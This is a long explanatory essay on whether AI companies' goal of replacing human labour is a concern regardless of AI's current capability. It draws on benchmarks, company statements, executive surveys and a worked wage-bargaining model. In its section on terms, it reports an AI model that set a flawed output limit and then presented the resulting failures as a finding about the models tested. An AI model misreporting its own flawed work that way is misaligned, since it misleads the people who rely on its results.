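# Is AI companies' goal of replacing human labour a concern whatever AI can currently do?

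## The question and what "independent of capability" means

Several AI companies have said they are building systems to do most or all of the work people are now paid to do. Critics object to that goal and to how the companies pursue it, and they say their objection holds regardless of how capable AI is today. Others, including some who dislike the companies just as much, reply that such criticism always depended on the technology not working and weakens as the technology improves. In 2026 this became a dispute among the critics.

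The answer depends heavily on what "however good or bad" means. Critics raise several objections, about wages and jobs, electricity and water, the people who label training data, the power of a few firms, and losing control of AI altogether. Some of these objections would be much the same if AI had stopped improving years ago, while others would mostly disappear. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and a rough idea of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

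### Terms

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests or uses it. It is separate from how widely people use the system and from what they expect later systems to do. For example, a model that can draft good contracts has that capability even if nobody in the office has opened it.

Labour replacement means that AI does a paid person's work, so the employer no longer needs that person for it. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do more or better work, but the employer still needs that person. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came across both when it tried models on its own staff's regular tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. On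 a small pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that only a knowledgeable person would catch. It set such a low limit on how much text the tested models could produce that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

A worker can lose a task to AI without losing the job, because a job consists of many tasks. If the hours saved on charts go into other work, the employer needs the worker as much as before. The distinction is less clear for a team, because a tool that lets four people do the work of five augments four workers and replaces the fifth.

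Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Employers might still keep human workers for reasons of cost, law or taste, so reaching AGI in OpenAI's sense would not by itself amount to replacement. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp define AGI more loosely as hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, and add that nobody should treat it as inevitable.

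### What AI can do in late 2026

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the leading model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. But in an Epoch study published the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real Epoch work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and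 GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

These results are compatible, given how METR calculates a model's time horizon. It times human experts on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and takes the time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human testers start each task with little context, like a new hire, so the models are not being compared with people who know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR has found that models do worse under those conditions.

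The trend in METR's time horizons also seems more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

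The models lag most clearly in judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. An informed person could conclude from all this evidence that AI is close to doing most office work, or that it is still some way off. Critics therefore have reason to want an argument that doesn't depend on which conclusion is right.

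### Three tests of independence

Someone who says an objection does not depend on capability may be claiming any of three things. In practice, one can hold without the others, so each needs a name.

An objection passes the *present-harm test* if the harm it describes happens at today's capability. This is the easiest of the tests to pass, but passing it proves less than critics sometimes suppose, because some harms happen today because capability is low. For example, a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose does harm now, but a better chatbot might not make that mistake, so an objection based on that harm gets weaker as chatbots improve.

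An objection passes the *evidence test* if a critic can show the harm without settling what AI can do. For example, an inspector can measure the noise from a data centre without any view on how capable language models are. This test comes closest to the plain meaning of "independent of capability", which is that the objection would stand even if today's AI were much worse or much better.

The *trade-off test* is whether greater benefits could outweigh the harm. Many objections that pass the other tests have difficulty passing this one, because the size of the benefits depends on what AI can do, or will be able to do. Müller and Spielkamp quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in 2025 about AI's energy use and answered that what "we're going to get back" would far outweigh the energy used. Although the objection had nothing to do with capability, his answer was a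 forecast of it.

A critic can block that argument by holding that benefits do not cancel this kind of harm. Müller and Spielkamp appeal to rights-based ethics, in which violations of basic rights "cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere". This is a heavy philosophical commitment, plausible for forced labour but less so for a higher electricity bill. The word "elsewhere" also matters, because a critic might accept that compensating the people harmed can put things right but deny that benefiting strangers does.

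Suppose a company runs gas turbines next to a town to power a data centre. Residents breathe the exhaust now, and an air monitor can detect it whatever the AI models can do, so the objection passes the present-harm and evidence tests. Now suppose the models help design a drug that saves many lives. Plenty of people would say the drug justified the exhaust, at least if the company had provided filters and compensation. For them, the objection fails the trade-off test because the AI turned out to be capable.

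### Harm that comes from expecting success

A goal can do harm now only because people believe it will succeed, so current capability needs to be distinguished from expected capability. OpenAI is a clear example of a company whose goal exceeds what its technology can currently do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company has reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that, for now, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Progress since then looks uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running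 models.

A student deciding whether to start a doctorate in machine learning cannot wait until 2028 to see whether OpenAI meets its target. A student who decides against the doctorate because of that target will still have given it up if OpenAI misses the date.

Employers and investors are in the same position, and what they believe may be wrong. METR's graph circulates widely online, and *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the usual subtext of the posts as being that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts badly overshoot. Naam found that extrapolating from METR's data predicts tasks 33 times as long as those that models complete with 80% success inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long inside Google. Some gap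 is to be expected, because a company's own projects are messier than a benchmark. But if Naam is even roughly right, people are making decisions based on capabilities that AI doesn't have.

Harm of this kind passes the present-harm test, but it is not fully independent of capability, because it depends on beliefs about capability. If everyone became convinced that the goal was out of reach, the harm would stop. If AI improves, the belief that the goal is achievable spreads and the harm grows, which is the opposite of the claim that critics lose ground with each new model. This is also awkward for the critics, because anyone who warns loudly that mass replacement is coming may help spread the belief that causes the harm.

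An aim-based objection is an objection to what a company is trying to bring about, whether or not it succeeds or anyone believes it will. Someone who thinks it is wrong to try to make most people's work unnecessary would still think so if the attempt were secret and had no chance of success.

### Safety concerns and social concerns

People who worry about AI also disagree about what kind of concern it is. A safety concern is about severe or irreversible harm, or about humans losing control of AI systems. A social concern is about rights, livelihoods, who gains and loses, and whether the people affected were consulted. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* finds this division in the factions' vocabulary, with one talking about safety and another about ethics or integrity. It treats the debate as a contest over power and resources as much as over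 AI.

The goal of replacing labour raises concerns about both livelihoods and safety, and which is more serious depends on the work being automated. OpenAI's automated researcher threatens the livelihoods of a small and well-paid profession, which is not the most urgent social problem. The safety concern is far more serious, because a system that does AI research can help to build its own successors. OpenAI says that whether to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control. Automating call-centre work, by contrast, could cost a very large number of people their income without directly bringing anyone closer to losing control of AI.

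The "not directly" is disputed. Müller and Spielkamp sketch a path from social harms to catastrophic ones, in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy fails to coordinate, and a society that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as the more familiar story of an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, and they complain that it gets much less attention. They don't estimate how likely each step is, but the sketch is enough to show that social harms need not be minor.

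Social concerns often pass the present-harm test, while safety concerns mostly fail it because the worst harms lie in the future and depend on systems not yet built. On the trade-off test, a safety concern about human extinction can seem to outweigh almost any benefit. Müller and Spielkamp distrust this reasoning because, if even a 1% chance of catastrophe is multiplied by nearly endless future generations, no harm to people alive today can compete. Their objection applies equally to optimists who multiply a small chance of utopia in the same way, so a critic who rejects one calculation has to reject the other.

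### Where the argument comes from

The dispute goes back at least to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which objected to the race for ever larger language models. Training them used a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit. The training text, scraped from the internet in quantities that nobody could check, carried prejudice into the models. The paper also described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost that job in the dispute over the paper. According to Schneier on Security, she was fired for pointing out the risks of such models; Google said she resigned.

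The objections and the claim about meaning are independent of each other. The energy objection passes the evidence test, and it would be just as strong if the models understood every word. But the phrase "stochastic parrot" was what people remembered, and many readers took it as a claim about what the models would ever be able to do. As the models improved, it was easy to assume that the rest of the paper was out of date too.

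In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The team behind the 2021 paper replied within days that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That argument blames companies and does not depend on a theory of what language models are. The question of whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" came from the pause letter. The reply's complaint about labour concerned a different group, the people whose work and data had gone into making the models.

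## What AI companies say about replacing human work

Anyone who objects to a company's aim needs evidence that the company has that aim. AI companies have described their aims in charters, interviews, blog posts and pitches to investors, and the descriptions aren't always consistent. Some of these kinds of statement are stronger evidence than others.

A company's mission statement is good evidence of its aims, because the company chose the words and outsiders can hold it to them, but the words are often vague. A forecast shows what the speaker expects, or wants others to expect, which can differ from what the speaker wants to happen. A sales pitch shows what a company thinks customers or investors will pay for, and the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Product design, meaning what the company builds and spends money on, is the hardest of the four to fake, but it can still be ambiguous,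 since the same coding agent can help a programmer or replace the programmer.

A critic can study the record without deciding how capable AI is. If it shows that a company aims to replace human labour, an objection to that aim has the evidence it needs.

### The charter, Mechanize and Amodei's warning

OpenAI's 2018 charter is the oldest of the important statements. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it safely.

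OpenAI's charter firmly states the goal of building AI that could replace most workers, but it leaves open whether OpenAI wants employers to replace them. Some critics think that measuring AI against paid work reveals an intention to replace workers. They may be right, but OpenAI may also have chosen this measure because paid work is easier to observe than intelligence.

Mechanize, a startup that launched in April 2025, was much more explicit. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mechanize's website said it aimed to "enable the full automation of the economy". Its leader, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch AI, the research group that tests models on its own staff's work, and two former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. The website called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers in the United States earn about $18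 trillion a year in total, and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. Mechanize planned to start with office work, which doesn't require robots, and its product would be simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise job tasks.

Mechanize's mission, pitch and product are all about replacing human labour. The company expects this to bring "explosive economic growth" and higher living standards. Besiroglu's replies to critics were less consistent. He told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", but there would be no such roles if Mechanize succeeded in automating everything. He also replied that people have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. That is more consistent with full automation, but people who own no assets and receive no welfare would have none of this income.

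Mechanize's stated aim is good evidence of what Mechanize wants, but a startup's aim is little evidence of what OpenAI or Google wants. Mechanize's launch drew ridicule and anger online, including from people who work on AI risk. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Dyos also mentions other startups, including Mercor and Artisan, that promised to do away with human labour but set out to automate particular tasks or departments.

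The best-known statement of 2025 came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* reports that later that year, at a summit in Washington, he called it "likely" that AI would take over jobs and spoke of a need to warn the world. Amodei presented his forecast as a warning. Foreseeing job losses is different from wanting them, but someone who foresees them and keeps building the technology that would cause them has at least accepted them.

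Some later accounts also exaggerate the forecast. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) describes it as a prediction that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but the original claim covered only half of junior white-collar jobs and no senior ones. Critics who quote executives as evidence of the industry's aims should check the original wording, because exaggerated versions are easy to find.

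### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further than Amodei. He said that AI would fully automate the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other white-collar workers "within the next 12 to 18 months". He softened the claim on a podcast released on June 8 that year. Mousicos reports that Suleyman said he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not to replace their roles altogether.

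Suleyman's June claim is weaker than his February one, though he called it a clarification. That description has some merit, since a worker can lose tasks to AI and keep the job. But it is hard to see what would remain of an accountant's job once AI had fully automated its tasks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said by video at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off". Mousicos counts Amodei among those who backed away that month from the idea that AI would cause job losses.

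All of these were retreats from forecasts. A company can be wrong about how fast jobs will disappear and still pursue the same goal. The events of mid-2026 therefore weakened the arguments of critics who had relied on executives' predictions, but not of those who had relied on the charter.

But OpenAI's account of its aims was also changing. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which the German technology outlet heise compares with the company's 2018 charter in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In 2018 OpenAI emphasised safety and the long-term risks of AGI. In the new principles Altman gives AGI less prominence and treats AI more as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration. He also promises "universal prosperity" and opposes the concentration of power in a few companies. Heise suggests that this stance on power could be a response to political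 pressure and looming regulation.

The statement closest to a denial came on June 8, the same day as Suleyman's podcast. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want AI to help people pursue their own goals, and they expect the human role to become more important as AI improves.

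The denial is narrower than it first appears, because a company could automate nine-tenths of paid work without reaching "entirely" or "everything". Altman and Pachocki want people to keep judging what matters. They list setting direction, making tradeoffs and bringing taste and care to the work, and they add that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". Some people, such as executives, are paid to do that now, but most jobs consist largely of carrying out what someone else has decided. If everyone decided what was worth doing and AI did it, there would be very little paid work, and that would still be consistent with their statement.

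Altman and Pachocki repeat the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without offering a new definition of AGI. They list three main goals for OpenAI. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, and they expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". That wording sounds like augmentation, at least for the researchers OpenAI still employs. The other two goals are to speed up the economy while working to share the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

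In the essay, OpenAI's leaders publicly reject an unqualified goal of full automation, like Mechanize's, and critics can now quote that back at them. But the rejection rules out only the most extreme version of labour replacement.

### A market nearly as large as the US economy

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, was likely to tell investors that its total addressable market was above $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, two months before Anthropic published its prospectus. They described a planned pitch, which is weaker evidence than a published commitment.

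How Anthropic reached its $30tn figure matters more than the figure's size. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, reports that, according to the Journal's sources, Anthropic looked at the full scope of work that AI models could complete. A software company would normally start from what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, that if Claude does a piece of work from end to end, the market for it is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

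Anthropic's claimed market is about 92% of US output, which is $32.5 trillion a year, and about a quarter of world output. It is half of Mechanize's figure for all wages worldwide. Dina compares it with the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of listed US companies. That revenue was $2.4 trillion in the previous year, less than a twelfth of the market Anthropic claims.

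Companies about to sell shares have claimed enormous markets before. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travel by private car or public transport. WeWork, the office-rental company, cited $3 trillion in a share offering it later abandoned. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion before its listing. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's number "nonsense" designed to extract money from unwitting investors.

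### How much replacement Anthropic's plans need

Anthropic's actual plans are far smaller. Nolan reports that the company hopes to reach nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, while Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* gives projected revenue of up to $200 billion for 2028. Either figure is about three times the company's current annual revenue. Sacra, which sells data on private companies, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

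The best comparison may be with what businesses already spend on software, which the technology analyst Ben Bajarin puts at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China (quoted in Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The table compares $200 billion with this and the other totals.

| Compared with | Yearly total | $200 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All wages worldwide, by Mechanize's figure | $60 trillion | 0.3% |
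| US output | $32.5 trillion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's reported market | $30 trillion | 0.7% |
| All US wages, by Mechanize's figure | $18 trillion | 1.1% |
| Revenue of 191 listed US technology companies | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Business software spending outside China | $1.5 trillion | 13% |

Anthropic could therefore meet its target by winning about an eighth of existing software budgets, even if no employer moved money from wages to AI. Its large customers could also spend more. Fried reports that half the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. If they tripled that spending and their other costs stayed the same, it would still be below 0.3% of their expenses.

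But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI replaces, because AI is usually cheaper than the person. If all of the $200 billion came from replacing workers, and Anthropic charged a tenth of the wages it displaced, employers would have stopped paying $2 trillion in wages, about 3% of the world total or 11% of the US total. Three companies with the same revenue and pricing would displace 10% of the world's wages. If Anthropic charged a hundredth of the wages instead, it alone would displace a third. So Anthropic could meet its plans by replacing very little work or a great deal, depending mostly on price and on how much of the revenue comes from augmenting workers rather than replacing them.

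The arithmetic may also explain why a company would mention wages to investors. According to Fried, the investment firm Theory Ventures estimates that a $2 trillion valuation, the level Anthropic is reportedly seeking, would require 50% growth. A company that started from Anthropic's present pace and grew by 50% every year would pass $1.5 trillion in sales in the eighth year, which is more than businesses outside China now spend on all their software. Few companies sustain such growth for nearly that long, but investors who hope for it need a larger source of revenue than software budgets, and wages are the largest available.

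### What Anthropic tells investors about jobs

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives its legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, with no mention of labour. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its actions. Workers who lose their jobs to Claude seem to belong to that last group, but the directors' duty to balance their interests is much weaker than a duty to protect them.

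Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds that Anthropic's prospectus lists job displacement, alongside catastrophic risk and rogue agents, as a possible cost to the company. The prospectus doesn't mention deskilling, the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, and it mentions overreliance once. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of AI harms with Oxfam, wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else. But a prospectus exists to warn investors, so this framing is to be expected and is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's leaders care about workers.

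*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage that comes closer to the critics' concerns, in which Anthropic warns that AI deployed at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". This is another forecast, and Anthropic expects to have some of that wealth.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Mowshowitz writes a widely read blog on AI and worries a good deal about this kind of self-improvement, which may partly explain the emphasis. But the plan closely resembles OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher.

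### Is replacement the industry's common goal?

In *Obsolete* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that AI companies' goal of replacing human labour is a concern whatever AI can currently do. Lovely says the companies share this goal, whatever else they disagree about. If Lovely is right, then when OpenAI talks about helping people and Anthropic talks about responsible development, they are describing how they would like to pursue the goal, and Mechanize differs from them mainly in being blunt about it.

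The $30 trillion pitch looks like strong support for Lovely. Companies often tell investors something different from what they tell the public, and they have legal reasons to be careful with investors. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would probably treat the number as "a kind of mission statement" (in Nolan's paraphrase) and build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products. If so, the people who follow the company most closely see the pitch as a guide to its goals.

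Others think the talk of replacement is mostly a way to raise money. In *The billion-dollar justification*, Stout (2026) argues that AI companies have taken in billions of dollars without the returns to justify them, so they have to promise to transform the whole economy, not just make people 20% faster. Stout notes that the same executives who predict the end of software engineering are hiring thousands of engineers, and that AI appears in only 4.5% of layoff plans from 2025. Stout thinks the real threat is to older software companies, whose products AI can replace. Stout runs webAI, another AI company, so he has an interest in making the leading firms look dishonest. The layoff data are also from 2025, when the models were much weaker. But the incentive Stout describes is real, and the arithmetic above fits the argument that replacing software would be enough.

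The two explanations are partly compatible, because an exaggerated number can still reflect a real aim. Uber was never going to carry everyone who travels by car or bus, but counting those journeys showed what it hoped to compete with. Similarly, the size of Anthropic's reported market is weak evidence, but the decision to measure it in work that people now do shows where the company expects to make money. If the claim is only bluster, Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a replacement of human work that it has no real plan to bring about, which would be a different reason to object.

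The record doesn't establish that the large companies want people out of work. Only Mechanize has declared full automation its purpose. OpenAI has committed to building systems that could do most paid work, but denies wanting to automate everything. Anthropic reportedly values its market by the work that AI could do, and warns about what may happen to the people who do that work now. These positions are compatible because the employer, rather than the AI company, decides who loses a job after buying a tool that makes the worker unnecessary. OpenAI can sincerely not want a world without work and still sell something that customers buy to employ fewer people.

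So Lovely's thesis is close to right if it means that the companies are all trying to build AI that could put people out of work, but too strong if it means that they share an intention to do that. The strongest evidence of a common project, both in what companies are building and in what they say, concerns the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to have AI do a growing share of this research, and both treat the plan as central to their future. AI research is a small part of the labour market, but progress in automating it could speed up the automation of everything else.

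## How the goal affects workers before it is reached

Employers decide who loses a job to AI, and they often have to decide before they know what it can do. A manager who hires someone in December 2026 usually expects to need that person in 2028. If an AI company says its systems will do the work by then, the manager has a reason not to hire.

Announcing this goal can affect workers in three ways. Employers can cut jobs, or stop filling them, because they expect AI to take over. They can keep their staff but pay them less, because AI might replace them. And researchers can spend years building systems to replace people instead of tools to help them.

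### Cutting jobs because of a forecast

An anticipatory layoff is a job cut that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work, before anyone has shown that AI can. A hiring freeze based on the same expectation is harder to notice. Suppose a department has 50 staff and ten leave each year. The manager reads Suleyman's February 2026 prediction that AI will automate most office tasks within 18 months, and decides that training ten replacements would be a waste. The other 40 cover the work while they wait for the software. If it never arrives, the department has still shrunk by a fifth without firing anybody, and the ten people who would have been hired don't know that AI was the reason they weren't.

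In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which sells software for online shops, told teams that before asking for more staff they must show why AI couldn't do the work. A team that can't show this doesn't get the extra person, whether or not AI can do the work well.

For a January 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world to find out how common such decisions are. About 60% said their organisation had already reduced its headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 29% said it was hiring fewer people for that reason. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use.

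The results of a larger survey are much less alarming. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, roughly 60% expected no effect, about 15% expected a cut of less than 5%, and about 5% expected a larger cut. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so their forecasts were probably based more on what they had read and heard than on their own experience.

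The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. An executive who froze hiring because AI was coming could truthfully tell one survey that the firm had cut staff in anticipation of AI, and the other that AI itself had had no effect so far. Firm size may also explain some of the difference, since a representative sample consists mostly of small firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 executives, found that larger companies anticipated cuts because of AI while smaller ones expected modest gains in employment. Even so, 60% is hard to reconcile with 90%. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is the better guide to how common the cuts are, because central banks helped to recruit most of its executives and confirm who they were.

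### Does the technology have to work?

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights activist, argues that people can lose their jobs to a technology that doesn't work well. Even if AI can't do someone's job, they can lose it once a salesman persuades their boss that it can. Doctorow's favourite example is radiology. A hospital could have its radiologists look again at any scan where AI software disagrees with them, which would catch more tumours but cost more. Doctorow thinks investors are instead funding a product that would let the hospital fire most of its radiologists and have the rest quickly approve the software's readings and take the blame for its mistakes.

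The journalist Brian Merchant makes a related argument in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The machines often made worse cloth than skilled workers did, but the cloth was cheap and factory owners could sell it. Merchant has since written about illustrators, copywriters and translators who are losing work for much the same reason.

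Critics say that AI can't do a job and will also take it. Both can be true, though some people hear a contradiction. Better AI would affect Doctorow's argument and Merchant's differently. Doctorow's hospital has made a mistake, which it may discover and correct. If the software became as good as a radiologist, the hospital would no longer be mistaken, and the job losses would be ordinary labour replacement. Merchant's client knows that the illustration is worse and buys it anyway because it costs almost nothing. A better model would improve the client's picture without helping the illustrator.

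Some evidence suggests that employers are making the first kind of mistake. In a study by the research firm Gartner, 80% of the companies surveyed reported reducing their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). An article in Fortune (2026) suggests one reason. It compares millions of employees' reviews of their jobs with company finances, AI investments and layoff announcements. It concludes that layoffs turn the remaining employees against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the best predictors of whether a firm becomes more productive with it. If so, a company that cuts jobs because it expects large gains from AI makes those gains less likely.

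Hoque, Davenport and Scade report in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that some employers have already changed their minds about job cuts, because the cuts left gaps in their organisations' knowledge and the AI needed more human supervision than expected. AlphaSense, which sells market research, cites a prediction by the research firm Forrester that employers will reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. If they do, the harm would be smaller and shorter than the announcements suggest. But a company that starts hiring again doesn't have to take back the people it dismissed, or offer them their old pay.

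### The bargaining threat

Employers can also gain from a forecast of automation without cutting jobs. The bargaining threat is the effect that a credible option to automate has on pay and conditions, even if the employer never uses it.

Suppose a worker produces 100 for an employer and could earn 40 elsewhere. If they fail to agree on a wage, the worker takes the other job and the employer gets nothing. If they agree, they get 60 more in total than they would apart. If they split this surplus evenly, the worker earns 70 (40 plus 30) and the employer keeps 30.

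Suppose the employer now believes there is a one in four chance that software would yield a profit of 80 without the worker. The employer's fallback, meaning what it can expect if the two fail to agree, is now worth a quarter of 80, or 20. The surplus shrinks to 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, and the worker's wage is 40 plus half of that surplus, or 60. The worker produces as much as before, and the employer hasn't bought any software, but 10 has moved from the worker to the employer.

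Even if the worker knows the software is useless, an employer who believes it might work would still rather try it than pay a wage above 80. The effect on the wage comes entirely from the employer's belief. If the worker can prove to the employer that the software won't work, the employer's estimate of its chance of success falls from one in four to zero, the fallback is worth nothing again, and the wage returns to 70. Such proof is hard to find in practice. A worker can show that today's software fails, but employers are usually thinking about next year's.

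Each ten-percentage-point rise in the employer's estimate lowers the wage by another 4. When the estimate reaches three in four, the employer's fallback is worth 60, no surplus is left to share, and the wage is down to 40. Above that, the employer would rather let the worker go and risk relying on the software, so a strong enough belief causes anticipatory layoffs instead of lower pay.

If other employers hear the same forecast and the worker could now earn only 30 elsewhere, the wage falls from 60 to 55. But AI may also make the worker more productive. If it raised output from 100 to 130, a worker who could still earn 40 elsewhere would get 75 despite the threat, more than the original 70. In this example, workers gain if AI adds more to what they produce than to what the employer could expect without them.

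Real employers seldom cut pay outright. They are more likely to raise it by less than inflation. US prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so pay that stayed the same lost almost 4% of its value.

Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Why We Fear AI* (2025) with Ingeborg Glimmer, thinks that AI's main economic function is to put pressure on wages, more than to raise productivity. Translation is the clearest case. An agency runs a text through a machine, then pays a translator a lower rate to correct the result, even if correcting takes almost as long as translating from scratch. AI has not replaced the translator, but it has let the agency treat skilled work as a cheaper kind of work. AI can have this effect without being good enough to replace workers, but it has to be of some use.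 If the machine's drafts were complete nonsense, the agency would have nothing to send for correction.

Employers had noticed this use of machines long before computers. Charles Babbage, who designed the first mechanical computers, praised machinery in 1832 as a check on the idleness and dishonesty of workers. He also described a strike by men who welded gun barrels by hand. Their employer owned a patent for doing the job with rollers but had hardly used it because hand welding was so cheap. The strike led the employer to try the rollers again, this time successfully, and the welders' wages fell permanently. The patent had done the welders little harm while hand work was cheaper, but it gave their employer an alternative when they went on strike.

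### What researchers choose to build

In the bargaining example, the wage depends on how much the worker produces and how much the software could earn alone, and researchers influence both. A tool that raised the worker's output to 130 but was useless without the worker would increase the wage from 70 to 85.

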